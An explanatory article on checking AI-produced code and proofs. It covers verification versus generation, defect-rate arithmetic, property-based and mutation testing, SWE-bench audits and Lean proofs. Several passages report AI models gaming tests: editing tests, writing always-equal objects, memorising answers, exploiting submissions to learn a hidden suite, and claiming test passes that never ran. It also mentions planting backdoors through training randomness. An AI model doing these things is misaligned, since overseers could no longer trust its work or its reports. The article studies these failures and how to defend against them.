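# Checking AI-produced work through verification and adversarial review

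## Why people cannot check everything AI produces

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to keep human supervision effective as AI systems produce more work, and harder work, than people can examine unaided. The work considered here is code, mathematics and research. AI companies already leave much of it to their own models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). A person or a system still has to decide which work to merge, publish or build on. Any step that accepts or rejects work is a check, whether it uses a test, a proof checker, a second model or a human reader. The model that produced the work is the author model.

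Researchers have used the term "scalable oversight" for two somewhat different problems. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires. The first problem is a lack of time, and the second is a lack of skill. An engineer who could follow any single code change in an afternoon doesn't have time to review two hundred in a morning, and would lack the skill to check a proof in algebraic geometry even with a free month. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes both problems for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. An agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or outside the reviewer's expertise.

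*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that lack of time is a more central obstacle to checking AI work than lack of skill, which discussions of the subject tend to emphasize. A person would eventually understand any one of an AI system's actions, but there are too many to investigate them all. A team with 100 hours of review time a week and 1,000 changes to look at has six minutes for each, which limits how subtle a fault it can find. At the extreme, lack of time has the same effect as lack of skill, because nobody will uncover a fault that would take a project's whole budget to find. The essay also mentions delay, since an agent may have to sit idle until its last action has been reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what experts can understand. That seems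 right for most software but less clearly right for advanced mathematics, where only a handful of people may be able to judge a result, however long they have.

Three responses recur in the research. The first is to require checkable outputs, which the author model must deliver in a form that a test or proof checker can accept or reject against a specification (a statement of what the work must do or show). The second is to use reviewer models, which are AI models that judge the work or look for faults in it, sometimes by debating each other in front of a judge. The third is steering, which means supervising the pipeline that produces the work by changing its instructions, guides and review rules instead of repairing individual outputs. All three depend on the hope that checking whether work is good takes less effort than doing it.

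### The argument that checking is easier than producing

In some cases, checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes twenty-three attempts, while checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, confirming the factors takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible, a fact on which internet security depends. The multiplication also checks the entire claim, so no other part of it could be wrong.

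A research plan is much harder to check than an answer that can be confirmed by multiplication. Suppose a model proposes a two-year programme of experiments and a committee has to judge whether it is sound. An experienced reader will notice a missing control group, but the plan may also fail because its main measurement does not track what it is supposed to, or because of a rival explanation that nobody on the committee has thought of. The sure way to find out is to run the experiments, which is most of the work of the research. A model can write a plausible plan in a minute. It is certainly easier to produce a plan that looks sound than to tell whether it is, even if producing a sound plan may still be harder than judging one.

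This case matters because the best-known uses of the argument concern research. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set it out in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do most of the work in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, while people concentrated on evaluating the results. He supported the claim that evaluation is generally easier than doing the work with examples from computer science and everyday life. Solutions to problems in the class called NP can be checked quickly, but most computer scientists believe that many of these problems cannot be solved quickly. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build, and companies can assess employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working.

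Leike's example from research is an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours in total to review, yet the committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. Leike calls this rate incredibly high, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers by lottery would agree on 62.5% of them. Agreement also measures consistency rather than correctness, since two committees can agree on a paper that is wrong. The result does support his narrower claim that a few hours of reading give reviewers some real information about months of work.

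In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike applied the same reasoning to reviewer models. The difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise as AI improves, so unaided evaluation eventually stops working. But a person who would never have found a bug in a large code base can often confirm it once a model points to the line and supplies an input that triggers it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, put the general claim more strongly in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, writing that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, as Christiano reads him, holds that people could not verify the contributions to alignment research that AI systems would propose. Christiano offered his claim as a summary of practical experience, in a list of disagreements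 that he says he mostly states without argument.

John Wentworth, who also works on alignment, thinks the general claim only seems true because of how the examples are selected. His post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* points out that problems in NP are by definition the ones whose solutions are easy to check, so examples from that class can't show that checking is easier in general. His counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program halts. A comment under the post reverses the factoring example. Multiplying two large primes takes little computation and produces a number with exactly two prime factors, but a checker given only the number has to factor it to confirm this.

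Several people in the same discussion replied that the checker can demand better evidence. If whoever supplies the number also supplies its two prime factors, the check is quick again. Someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one too tangled to judge can ask for a simpler one. This is a good answer, and it is essentially the reasoning behind checkable outputs. How easy work is to check depends heavily on its form, and the person who commissions the work has some control over that form. However, rejecting whatever the checker cannot confirm means rejecting some sound work. The approach also assumes that the checker knows when to be unsure. A deceptive author will look for work that seems clear but is wrong, and a reviewer who feels no doubt has no reason to send it back.

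Leike concedes that work by an adversary may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. For example, encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a given block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. He also leaves open how far the principle that checking work is easier than producing it holds for code that nobody is allowed to run. If a program might contain an attack, running it to see what happens is unsafe, and rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

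Wentworth's wider objection does not depend on an adversary. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he claims that research into almost any object in his house, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, would reveal flaws that he did not notice when he bought it and that could have been fixed cheaply. The seller has no reason to fix a flaw that buyers do not know to look for. He expects the same when people delegate research to AI, because they will not know what to pay attention to and the results will have important flaws that are not obvious. One commenter answered that buyers with little time still do far better by choosing among other people's products than by making their own, and that what they later learn about popular goods is mostly good news. Wentworth himself says his view would take a lot of work to test because it makes weak claims about many things, and no one in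 the exchange offers a measurement that would settle it.

### Easier than producing, and easy

Part of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that checking is easier than producing with the claim that checking is easy. Checking can be easier than producing and still take a lot of effort or give unreliable results. By Leike's own figures, reviewing a paper takes roughly an eightieth of the effort of producing it. If models wrote a thousand such papers a week, reviewing them would still take 12,000 hours, the full working week of 300 people.

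Reliability has a similar gap. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described using an OpenAI model that comments on code changes. Several times she thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, and only after an hour of digging found that the model was right. These comments were about as easy to check as they could be, since each gave the location of one alleged fault in code she had written. Confirming that a program has no faults is a different task, because confirming any number of individual bugs doesn't show that none remain.

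One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's halting example suggested that reviewing papers seems easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. The reply was that delegation doesn't require catching everything either. For many purposes, a meaningful probability of catching bad work is enough, and how large it must be can be worked out numerically.

### What an acceptance is worth

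A person relying on a check mostly wants to know the residual defect rate, which is the share of accepted items that are still defective. Three quantities determine it: the share of incoming work that is defective (d), the share of defective items that the check rejects (the catch rate, c), and the share of sound items that it rejects (the false alarm rate, f).

Take 1,000 code changes, with d = 0.2, c = 0.8 and f = 0.1. Of the 200 defective changes the check rejects 160 and lets 40 through. Of the 800 sound ones it rejects 80 and accepts 720. That makes 760 acceptances, 40 of them defective, or about 5.3%. In general:

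residual defect rate = d(1−c) / [d(1−c) + (1−d)(1−f)]

The numerator counts the defects that slip through and the denominator counts everything that the check accepts. A catch rate of 80% therefore does not mean that accepted work is 80% sound, or that 20% of it is bad. The answer depends on what went in, as the same check shows when only d changes:

| Share defective before the check (d) | Accepted per 1,000 | Defective among the accepted | Residual defect rate |
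|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 865 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 760 | 40 | 5.3% |
| 0.4 | 620 | 80 | 12.9% |
| 0.6 | 480 | 120 | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 340 | 160 | 47.1% |

When this check accepts an item, the odds that the item is defective are divided by (1−f)/(1−c), here 0.9/0.2 or 4.5, whatever the odds were beforehand. At d = 0.2, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:18, or one defective item for every eighteen sound ones. If c equals f, acceptance leaves the odds unchanged and so gives no information about whether the item is defective, however many items the check rejects.

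Most obviously, d rises when people give the author model harder work. Harder work probably also brings subtler mistakes, so c is likely to fall at the same time. If d doubles to 0.4 while c drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the residual defect rate rises from 5.3% to 27%. Someone who measured the check on last year's tasks and still quotes the old rate would understate the current one by a factor of about five.

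The false alarm rate has much less effect on the quality of accepted work. In the original example, cutting f from 0.1 to zero lowers the residual rate only from 5.3% to 4.8%, whereas raising c from 0.8 to 0.9 roughly halves it, to 2.7%. But false alarms waste time and goodwill. A third of all rejections in that example hit sound work, and the share rises to about 70% when only 5% of the incoming work is defective, even though the check is the same. Trębacz describes the tradeoff in code review. A model told to report every possible issue finds more of the real ones but also produces many wrong or trivial comments, while one told to report only serious bugs it is sure of wastes less of developers' time but misses more. Her team had to consider this tradeoff because developers stop using a reviewer whose comments are mostly noise.

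### Random and systematic misses

The formula treats c as a single number, but two checks with the same c can behave very differently. Suppose defects come in five equally common kinds. One check has an 80% chance of catching a defect of any kind, independently on each pass. Another always catches four of the kinds and never catches the fifth. After one pass over the 1,000 changes, each check has let 40 defects through, for a residual rate of 5.3%.

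If each check is run again on the changes it accepted, the check that misses at random catches 32 of its remaining 40 defects. It also discards 72 more sound changes, and the defect rate among accepted changes falls to 1.2%. The check with the blind spot catches none of its remaining defects. If its false alarms fall at random, it also discards 72 sound changes, which raises its defect rate slightly, to 5.8%.

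Leike gives an example of what a blind spot might look like in AI research. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) in a model. A reviewer who has never heard of this attack will read the training code, find nothing wrong and accept it. Reading the code more carefully will not help, and neither will asking colleagues who have not heard of the attack.

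Most real checks lie somewhere between these extremes. The systematic part makes the catch rate depend on which faults the author model makes. That mix may get worse because, according to a comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, choosing research strategies that look promising to a reviewer also favours strategies that fool the reviewer. Suppose the fifth kind in the example grows from a fifth of all defects to half, while the total number of defects stays the same. The catch rate drops to 0.5 and the residual defect rate rises to 12.2%, though the check works as before. Rejections fall from 240 per thousand to 180, which a manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the author model.

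## Turning requirements into tests

Tests are usually the easiest check to repeat. Many of the errors they miss involve behaviour that the specification left out. A usable specification states which inputs a program must accept, what results it must return for them, how it must respond to anything else, and which existing behaviour it must leave unchanged. It should be written before the author model starts, because people who write tests after reading finished code tend to record what the code does, including its mistakes. A model that writes both the code and its tests can build the same misreading of a requirement into both, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

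The requirement "Sort a list of whole numbers" doesn't specify what should happen to repeated numbers. A fuller version would require the function to accept any list of whole numbers, including an empty one, and return the same numbers from smallest to largest, each as many times as it appeared in the input.

### A function that passes every listed test

An engineer might begin with example tests, which pair particular inputs with expected outputs:

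| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| [] | [] |
| [7] | [7] |
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [5, -4, 0] | [-4, 0, 5] |

Suppose the author model delivers this Python function:

```python
def sort_list(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

Turning the list into a set discards repeated numbers. None of the four inputs contains a repeat, so the function passes all four tests, yet it returns [1, 2] for [2, 1, 2]. Example tests are easy to read, and a failure points to one concrete case. A pass shows only that the program handles the chosen examples. Any wider conclusion depends on how well the person who chose them anticipated possible mistakes.

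A property-based test replaces the list of examples with a rule that must hold for every valid input. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe its two parts: a generator, which draws inputs, and an oracle, which decides whether each output is acceptable. For a function f and a rule P, the test looks for a counterexample to the claim

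for every valid x, P(x, f(x)) holds.

They also use sorting to show that a rule can be too weak. A test that only requires the output to be in order will pass a sorting function that loses elements, so it would pass `sort_list` on every list. A test that requires the output to be a permutation of the input, with each number appearing as often as before, exposes the fault. Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, generates the inputs and simplifies any that fail. Here it might end at [0, 0], for which `sort_list` returns [0].

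Requiring the output to be in order and a permutation of the input determines the correct result for every list. But the test tries only a sample of lists, so the generator matters as much as the rule. If the generator draws five numbers from 0 to 9, about 70% of its lists contain a repeat. If it draws them evenly from a billion possible values, about one list in 100 million does, and the hundred lists that Hypothesis tries by default would almost certainly miss the fault. Both tests check the same property, so someone who reads only the property would think they were equally good.

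### Reference programs, fuzzing and planted faults

Sometimes a second program can supply the right answers. An engineer could compare `sort_list` with Python's built-in `sorted` on thousands of lists and find the fault without stating any property of sorting, provided some of the lists contained repeats. Agreement with a reference implementation shows only that the two programs gave the same answers on the inputs tried, and both could be wrong. Most new software also has no reference to compare with. A weaker version compares two runs of the same program on related inputs. For example, reversing a list shouldn't change its sorted form, but `sort_list` passes that test too.

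When there is no reference to compare outputs against, a model can judge whether they are correct. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) generates varied inputs from the specification, runs the code on them, and asks a model whether each input-output pair fits the specification. The model never sees the code, so it cannot be misled by code that merely looks right. It can still misjudge a pair, particularly where the specification is vague.

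Models can also write the properties, with mixed results. The survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) reports that model-written properties in earlier research were often trivial, such as requiring a result of the right type, or false. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) got better results with an agent that reads a package's code and documentation, writes properties, runs the tests and reconsiders each failure before reporting it. The agent produced 984 bug reports on 100 Python packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that a model had ranked highest, and judged 56% valid, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%. The model cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per valid bug, not counting people's time to separate valid reports from invalid ones.

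One valid report concerned a function in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, that sometimes returned negative samples from a distribution with no negative values. In one false alarm, the agent reported that a class in the `requests` library, which inherits from Python's dictionary type, didn't behave like a dictionary. A maintainer had already explained on GitHub that it was never meant to. The agent had the wrong specification, so a better generator would not have helped.

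Fuzzing needs far less specification. A fuzzer feeds a program many generated inputs and usually checks only for crashes, which are faults in almost any program. It would find nothing wrong with `sort_list`, which returns wrong answers without crashing. Naziri and colleagues compared specialised fuzzers with the agent that Maaz and colleagues built, now running on newer models. On the compilers GCC and Clang, two fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes and the agent found 4, with none in common. The fuzzers also reached more of the compilers' code, but most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results that only a property taken from the documentation could detect. Naziri and colleagues filed 136 reports across ten programs, excluding duplicates of other people's reports. Maintainers have confirmed 65, rejected 3 and not yet answered the rest.

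Mutation testing checks the tests themselves by making small changes to a program, called mutants, and rerunning the tests (*Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, 2026). Tests kill a mutant if their results change, and the mutation score is the share of mutants they kill. Suppose an engineer starts with a correct sorting function and plants the call to `set`. The four example tests still pass, so the mutant survives, and the engineer knows to add a test that sorts a list with a repeated number.

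A mutation score estimates the catch rate c, but only for the planted faults. If real mistakes are subtler, the true catch rate is lower. Mutation testing also cannot reveal a missing requirement, since it only alters existing code. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) argues that fixed rules generate mutants easily, but the human effort of reviewing them often outweighs that advantage. Some mutants don't change the program's behaviour, so no test could detect them, and somebody has to identify them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a better use of that effort, in which engineers state a concern in words, a language model plants realistic faults of that kind, and the system generates tests that catch them.

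### When the tests are wrong

A faulty test can reject sound work, which raises the false alarm rate f, or accept bad work, which lowers c. Two audits by OpenAI indicate roughly how common these faults are in tests that many developers relied on. Both audits covered benchmarks derived from SWE-bench, which is built from real problems in open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its patch passes tests it hasn't seen, including those that came with the human fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to remove unfair ones.

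OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one and found material flaws in the tests or the problem description in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required one particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8% the tests checked behaviour not specified in the description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered two others that the original human patch had also fixed. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

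The 59.4% covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which were those its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. If the rest of the 500 problems were sound, about 16% of the whole benchmark would be flawed. The selection also favoured tests that reject correct patches, because they produce repeated failures. Tests that accept bad patches produce passes, so most of the problems with such tests were left out. The audit is therefore good evidence that SWE-bench Verified rejected correct patches, but it shows little about how many bad ones the benchmark accepted.

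OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks for closer review. In one review, AI agents checked the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement; 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of the full set. In another, five engineers checked each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken, but neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

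This second audit found errors in both directions. Strict tests and missing instructions caused sound work to fail, while tests with low coverage let incomplete work pass. The agents judged low coverage to be the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Models also seem to pass broken tasks often. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587, but the agents found only 531 tasks free of faults, so at least 56 of its passes were on broken tasks. By the engineers' count, at least 105 were. Some of these passes may be correct solutions to tasks with weak tests. Others may come from guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. OpenAI had seen this on SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that auditors considered almost impossible. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

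*Probe to Generate* (2026) shows how a weak test lets bad work through, using a task from SWE-bench Verified that changes how the web framework Django escapes special characters in text. The tests check the output of the escaping function but never run the code that later turns web addresses into links, which also has to change. A patch that leaves that code alone passes every test. Older repair tools did much worse on another benchmark, where a manual review cited in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that only 11 of 84 test-passing repairs were correct. But those tools could see the tests they had to pass, so the figure doesn't carry over to SWE-bench.

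### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

Maintainers may reject AI-written code even when it behaves correctly. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any other contribution. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

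After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. Some rejections concerned style or project conventions. Other patches failed to fix the problem or broke something else. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would get, so the gap may be smaller for current models or for agents that can respond to a review. Part of the gap also comes from incomplete specifications. If a project requires readable code in its own style, a description of the bug alone leaves out part of what the maintainer will judge.

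METR also looked for the opposite error, tests that reject valid patches. Maintainers found it in only one of 27 issues where patches had failed the tests. OpenAI's first audit probably got a different result because it examined problems that a strong model kept failing, while METR examined failures by several models, some of them fairly weak. As models improve, they make fewer ordinary mistakes, so faulty tests will cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

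### Passing by breaking the specification

An author model under pressure to pass may also cheat. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured this by altering tests to contradict the written specification. In one version they changed a single expected answer, and in the other they kept the original test and added a second one that required a different result for the same input. They told models to follow the specification, not to edit the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Any pass therefore meant the model had broken the specification.

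On 349 altered problems from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% when one test's expected answer was changed and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. The second result is stronger evidence of cheating, because a model might take a single odd test as a sign of what the user wants, but no legitimate program can return two different answers to the same question. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compared equal to anything, counted calls so as to answer differently the second time, or recognised the test's input and returned the expected value. On simpler single-file problems with one changed answer, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%. Honest work could not pass any of these tests, so the rates don't measure how often models cheat on ordinary tasks.

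Ordinary tests also leave room for shortcuts. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a full specification and visible tests of each feature, then scored the results with hidden tests that combined the features. For a database, the visible tests might join tables and group rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates, measured at the 90th percentile of runs, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the test inputs.

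Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming, which seems too strong because an agent can build two features in good faith and fail to make them work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming. The cause may not matter much to someone deciding whether to use the program, but it affects the remedy. Better visible tests would help an honest agent, but might only give a dishonest agent more answers to memorise.

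A single evaluation shows how much can depend on what counts as a pass. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts as cheating any exploit of a bug in the test environment or use of a strategy that the task forbids. The estimate changed greatly with the treatment of those attempts:

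| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though the model's outputs are the same in every row. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Other evidence led METR to believe that the model's software abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, so anyone who had just counted passes would have greatly overestimated its abilities. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having noticed the cheating.

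### Protecting the tests and what it costs

Hiding the tests prevents the author model from editing them or copying their answers. In ImpossibleBench, hiding them reduced cheating to near zero, but models also solved fewer of the original, possible problems because they could no longer use the tests to find their own mistakes. SpecBench avoids some of that loss by leaving one set of tests visible, though this requires writing a second, hidden set. Its tasks average 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The hidden tests must test only what the specification requires, or they will repeat the faults that OpenAI found.

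Hidden tests must also be inaccessible to the model being tested. GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite, and in another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Running the final tests on a separate machine after the model has finished prevents this, but it delays feedback. Even a result that shows only pass or fail reveals some information about a fixed test if the model can attempt it repeatedly.

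Letting the author model read the tests but not edit them is a compromise. Zhong and colleagues found that it restored performance on the original problems and stopped test editing, the main way Claude models cheated. Models could still cheat in other ways, and a person has to approve the correction when a test is wrong or a requirement changes.

Instructions are easier to use but less dependable. On contradictory single-file problems, telling the model to stop and report flawed tests cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench problems, stricter wording only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%. Letting models end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a small loss of performance on the original problems. Claude Opus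 4.1's rate changed much less. Someone also has to read the flags, including those raised over tests that were fine.

None of these measures helps if the tests never ran. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, has a category for runs where the agent claims that tests pass but its visible record contains no passing run. Other categories cover patches that weaken existing tests or suppress an error instead of fixing its cause. An honest report of success can also be out of date if the agent changed the code after the last test run. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes whether a check ran properly on the intended work from whether its judgement is sound, and ties each verdict to exact versions of the work, the check and the environment.

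The reviewing system should run the tests itself on the final version, using its own copy of the test files. It should also compare the number of tests that ran with the number expected, because some test tools report success when they find no tests. Rerunning everything takes little time on a small project. On a large one the full suite may take hours, so teams often run only the tests that seem relevant to a change, and they then need to list the skipped tests in the record.

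## Using machine-checked proofs

However long a test suite takes to run, it tries only some of the inputs a program could receive. A proof can cover all of them, and a proof assistant can check the proof without a human reader. Proof assistants are programs in which people or AI models write statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to verify each step. Most of the recent AI work uses one called Lean. Here is a small theorem in Lean, written with Mathlib, its main library of mathematics:

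```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) :=
  ha.add hb
```

The first two lines state formally that if `a` and `b` are natural numbers and both are even, then `a + b` is even. The names `ha` and `hb` stand for the two assumptions. The third line is the proof, which applies a library theorem to those assumptions.

Lean expands the third line into a proof term, in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem it uses. A small program called the kernel then works out what the term proves. The library theorem takes proofs that two numbers are even and yields a proof that their sum is even. The kernel confirms that `ha` and `hb` are proofs of the right kind, concludes that the term proves `Even (a + b)`, and compares this with the statement. If anything fails to match, it rejects the proof. The library theorem went through the same check earlier,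 as did everything it depends on, down to the axioms.

The kernel's check doesn't depend on where a proof came from or whether its author is trustworthy. One project on Reservoir, Lean's package index, accepts contributions from any AI agent on the grounds that the kernel rechecks each one, so even a hostile agent can't add a false proof.

A person still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses. For example, Mathlib defines `Even n` to mean that `n` equals `r + r` for some `r`. They also have to read the list of axioms, which Lean prints on request. Most of Mathlib rests on three standard axioms that few mathematicians would dispute. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine, and independently written kernels can recheck the same proof.

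### Reading the statement instead of the proof

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a swarm of its agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by rewriting it in Lean. The work took 11 days and about 13 million lines of code, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. Nobody has to read those lines to trust the result, because Lean checks the proof. Readers can check the statement themselves, since it fits on one line and uses only arithmetic: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. By November, Anthropic had cut the time to 30 hours without changing the statement readers need to check.

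The human effort required therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, while a longer proof takes only more machine time. If each of a thousand papers came with a formal proof and a reader needed half an hour to check each statement, the checking would take 500 hours, compared with 12,000 hours for ordinary review based on Leike's figures.

Machine checking saves less work when the definitions are long or don't exist yet. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on formalization, gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to an elliptic curve. He pointed out in a November 2025 discussion, preserved in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), that Mathlib had no definition of either quantity at the time. Somebody would have to write both definitions before the conjecture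 could be stated in Lean, and somebody else would have to check them.

Formalizing a proof can also take a lot of machine time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a benchmark of unsolved mathematics, describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalized. The machine time needed should fall as the libraries of formalized results grow. Formalizing old work also reveals mistakes in it. The startup Axiom Math says it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages.

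### Statements that mean less than they seem to

The kernel establishes that a proof proves its formal statement, which may not be the statement anyone wanted. Lean's conventions make slips easy. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so `2 - 3` equals 0, and dividing by zero gives 0 instead of an error. A formula copied faithfully from a textbook can therefore mean something else. An impossible assumption can empty a theorem altogether:

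```lean
theorem anything (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 := by
  omega
```

No natural number is less than zero, so this theorem covers no cases, and the kernel accepts it. In a real theorem, the contradiction might come from combining six technical assumptions that are each reasonable alone.

A wrong definition is harder to spot because it may be in another file. If an author model wrote its own version of `Even` that held for every number, the theorem at the start of this section would look the same but establish nothing. Mistakes in translating mathematics into Lean were common until recently. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine describes the result as riddled with errors. Experts were satisfied with the later work by Anthropic and Axiom.

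Added axioms and unfinished steps are easier to catch. An author can declare any claim as an axiom, and Lean will then treat it as true. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean compiles the file with only a warning, so a system that looks only for errors will pass it. The list of axioms shows both, because `sorry` is listed there by name. A reviewing system should reject any proof that uses an axiom that isn't permitted. It should also supply its own copy of the statement to be proved, for the same reason it supplies its own tests. The public leaderboard run by Lean's developers checks submissions with a tool called comparator, which does both.

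No tool can supply the intended statement, so careful users write it themselves. According to Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, Boris Alexeev had an AI system called Aristotle complete the Lean proof for Erdős problem 367, one of many left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits".

### The easier version of Erdős problem 124

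Writing the statement by hand still left some questions open for problem 124, which Aristotle solved in November 2025. The problem starts from a set of whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of powers of numbers in the set, using each power of each number at most once.

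The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, a short argument works. List all the powers in increasing order and let x be the next one on the list. For each number d, the powers already listed are 1, d, d² and so on, up to the one before some power D that is at least x. They add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding these sums for all the chosen numbers gives

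total so far ≥ (x − 1) × [sum of 1/(d − 1)] ≥ x − 1.

So each new power is at most one more than the total of those before it. If the earlier powers can make every integer up to that total, adding the new power leaves no gap. The list starts with 1, so the powers can make every positive integer, not just the large ones.

Without the 1s the argument fails. The powers of 3, 4 and 7 then begin 3, 4, 7, 9, which cannot make 1, 2, 5 or 6, and the question becomes whether such gaps eventually stop. Erdős and three co-authors asked this harder version in a 1996 paper. Their version can also exclude any number of further low powers, and it requires that the chosen numbers have no common factor. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, wrote that Aristotle had solved the easier version and that its proof appears to have no bearing on the harder one.

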